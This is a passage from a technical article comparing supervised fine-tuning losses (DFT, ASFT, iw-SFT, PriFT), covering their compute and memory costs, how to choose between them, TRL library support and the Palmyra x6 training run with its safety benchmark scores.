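| iw-SFT | 8.29 | 100 | 15.8 |
| DAPO | 21.60 | 488 | 41 |
| GRPO | 51.24 | 484 | 98 |

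DFT adds almost no computation because it reuses a probability that training already computes. ASFT also needs the predictions of the frozen starting model, so every example must run through a second network. A normal training step has a forward pass, which computes predictions, and a backward pass, which computes gradients and takes about twice as much work. The frozen model needs only the forward pass, so it should add about a third to the computation. The measured increase in time was 24%, close to this estimate.

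The same reasoning cannot explain the 8.29 hours reported for iw-SFT, about sixteen times the time for SFT. The method itself does not require that much time. It uses two extra models, the fixed reference and the lagged copy, so it should take about 1.7 times as long as SFT, or 0.87 hours. The paper does not give its settings for iw-SFT, but the run may have made more passes through the data or moved models in and out of GPU memory. The researchers may also have counted hardware differently. The code that emmyqin released calls for eight GPUs, and 8.29 hours divided by eight is 1.04 hours, about twice the time for SFT.

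The memory figures are also hard to interpret. The paper reports all times from a single A100 GPU, but the largest A100 has 80 GB, less than ASFT and iw-SFT used. The figure for plain SFT looks too low. At 16-bit precision, the weights of LLaMA-2-7B take 13.5 GB, and full training with AdamW also stores a gradient and two running averages for each weight, for a total of 54 GB. The researchers may have split the work between GPUs or kept some of the data elsewhere.

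A frozen copy has no gradients or running averages, so it should add only 13.5 GB of memory, but ASFT used 49 GB more than SFT. The KL anchor accounts for some of the rest, because it compares the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position. As expected, the 12 GB gap between ASFT and iw-SFT is roughly the size of one more frozen copy.

LoRA removes the need for a second copy of the model, because its small added matrices contain everything learned in fine-tuning and switching them off restores the starting model. The 41 GB figure is low partly because LoRA trains far fewer weights, and the table has no plain SFT run with LoRA to show how much memory the anchor adds. ASFT with LoRA averaged 39.45% on the medical tests, against 42.03% for full ASFT, and used a learning rate 25 times higher. The paper mistakenly says that both models must be in memory when answering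 questions. The anchor is part of the training loss, so the finished model runs alone.

PriFT avoids most of this overhead by running the starting model over the data once, before training. This adds a third to the computation if training makes one pass through the data, and a ninth if it makes three. PriFT then stores one weight per token, which takes about 2 MB for a million tokens. Doing the same for ASFT would take about 64 GB, because it needs a value for each of the 32,000 tokens in LLaMA-2's vocabulary at every position in the data.

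Adding the plain SFT loss, multiplied by a small weight α, to the DFT loss requires no second model. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* found that training with this combined loss gave an average score of 27.5% on mathematics at α = 0.01, but only 16.8% at α = 10, where the SFT term dominates. Plain SFT on the same data scored 16.7%.

### Choosing a loss from the data

A developer can place a task on the model-capability continuum from the earlier section by running the base model over a few hundred training examples, in the exact prompt format planned for training, and averaging the token probability, exp(log_p), over the answer tokens. In Li and colleagues' results, the 1 − p loss did better when this average was near 0.8, and NLL did better when it was below 0.1. They report no averages between 0.1 and 0.5, so the point where NLL becomes the better loss is unknown.

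A high mean can hide the few tokens that matter most, such as corrections to a formula that the model confidently gets wrong. The mean can also be low on a subject the model knows well because the layout is unfamiliar.

It helps to read some of the tokens to which the model gives a low probability, especially where its entropy is also low, because there it puts most of its probability on other tokens. If the low-probability tokens are mostly arbitrary wording or mistakes, DFT is a reasonable choice. If they are facts or corrections, plain SFT is safer. The base model's accuracy can't replace this check, since Qwen2.5-7B started at 65% on medical questions and lost nearly 20 points after DFT.

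A run takes about half an hour, so the best way to choose a loss is to train with both and compare the results on held-out problems. The comparison should include plain SFT at a lower learning rate, which preserved far more of the model's instruction following in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*'s experiments. It should also use the sampling temperature planned for the finished model, because DFT's sharpening may matter less at low temperatures. Short trials can mislead, though, because with LLaMA-2-7B on medical questions, DFT overtook SFT only with the largest training set.

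If RL will follow, the trial should include that stage. Zhao's study and one by Wang and colleagues both list scores for DFT followed by RL. Wang and colleagues ran 100 steps of DAPO from several starting points, and their results for DFT are mixed.

| Average@16 after DAPO | Started from SFT | Started from DFT | Started from PriFT-mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.22 | 35.22 | 38.96 |
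| Qwen3-8B-Base | 42.67 | 39.63 | 47.65 |

Before RL, DFT led SFT by 13 points on both models. After RL, it led by three points on the smaller model and trailed by three on the larger one.

### Library support

TRL, an open-source training library from Hugging Face, includes DFT. According to *SFT Trainer*, the documentation for version 1.12.0, a developer selects it by setting `loss_type="dft"`. The only other options are two versions of NLL, so iw-SFT and ASFT are not built in. The trainer also accepts a custom loss function, which is enough for simple variants such as 1 − p.

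By default, TRL cuts each example, including the prompt, to its first 1,024 tokens, so a longer solution loses its final result. Wu and colleagues allowed 2,048 tokens. TRL's default learning rate is 0.00002, compared with 0.00005 in most of their runs.

DFT may also use more memory than TRL's default loss, which computes NLL in chunks to avoid storing the logits for every position at once. For 2,048 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, one full set of logits takes about 1.2 GB at 32-bit precision. TRL records the entropy of the model's predictions during training, which is useful with DFT because a rapid fall in entropy is a sign of sharpening.

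The settings listed in *Arguments* for LLaMA-Factory, another popular library, include none of these losses. The documentation is labeled a work in progress, though, so the code may support more than the page lists. For iw-SFT, the main option is still the separate trainer from emmyqin.

### Palmyra x6

The most prominent commercial use of these methods is Palmyra x6, a model for tasks that involve many steps and outside tools, such as financial research with web search. In *Palmyra x6 Technical Report*, Du, Kamble and colleagues (2026) describe building it from GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, about 40 billion of which are active for each token. They all work for Writer, which sells Palmyra x6.

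The training data came from 12 private datasets of recorded tasks, in which a model wrote every plan, tool call and answer. For each recording, a model received an outline of a successful attempt, with the answer and figures removed, and then did the task with real tools. Automatic checks discarded failed attempts and copying. Such data should suit a DFT-style loss, because a model can probably predict text from a similar model easily.

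The dataset was tiny. Du and colleagues do not give its size, but they mention a filter that kept 37% of the recordings and a filtered set of 240, which suggests about 650 in total. They trained on 64 GPUs for one pass in batches of 16, or roughly 40 steps, at a learning rate of 0.0000005. At this scale the frozen copy for the anchor takes a lot of memory, about 1.5 TB for its weights alone at 16-bit precision.

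The anchor has a strength of 0.1, but it is not quite the one in ASFT. It looks only at the demonstrated token and adds this penalty, where b is the token's starting probability and p its current one:

0.1 · (b/p − 1 − log(b/p))

The penalty is zero when p equals b. Combined with the DFT loss, it gives a gradient with respect to log p of −p + 0.1 · (1 − b/p). For "Whence", with b = 0.01, the two terms balance at p = 0.011, so the token's own updates can hardly raise its probability. The full KL anchor at the same strength would allow it to rise to about 0.90. For tokens that start above 0.025, Writer's penalty never outweighs the DFT term. The penalty therefore mainly stops the model from learning very unlikely tokens, which DFT already gives little weight. This may have made little difference in a run of 40 small steps.

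Du and colleagues compared plain SFT with ASFT in a set of 12 development runs, but they publish no scores from them. They tried a weaker anchor of 0.02 only with a higher learning rate, so the test could not isolate the anchor's effect.

Writer itself ran the six published tests, which are scored from 0 to 1. Palmyra x6 beat the company's previous default model by about 0.3 on three of them, and its average of 0.765 was higher than those of five widely used models. The report gives no scores for unmodified GLM-5.2 on these tests, so the gains could come largely from the stronger base model.

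The safety tests do include GLM-5.2, which scored similarly to Palmyra x6. On TruthfulQA, Palmyra x6 scored 80.6% and GLM-5.2 81.5%. On FORTRESS, which measures resistance to dangerous requests, Palmyra x6 scored 55.4 and GLM-5.2 58.4. Writer's standard system message, a set of instructions added to every conversation, raised the Palmyra x6 score to 67.0. The small differences between the models fit the claim that the anchor preserves existing behaviour, but such a short training run might have changed little even without an anchor.
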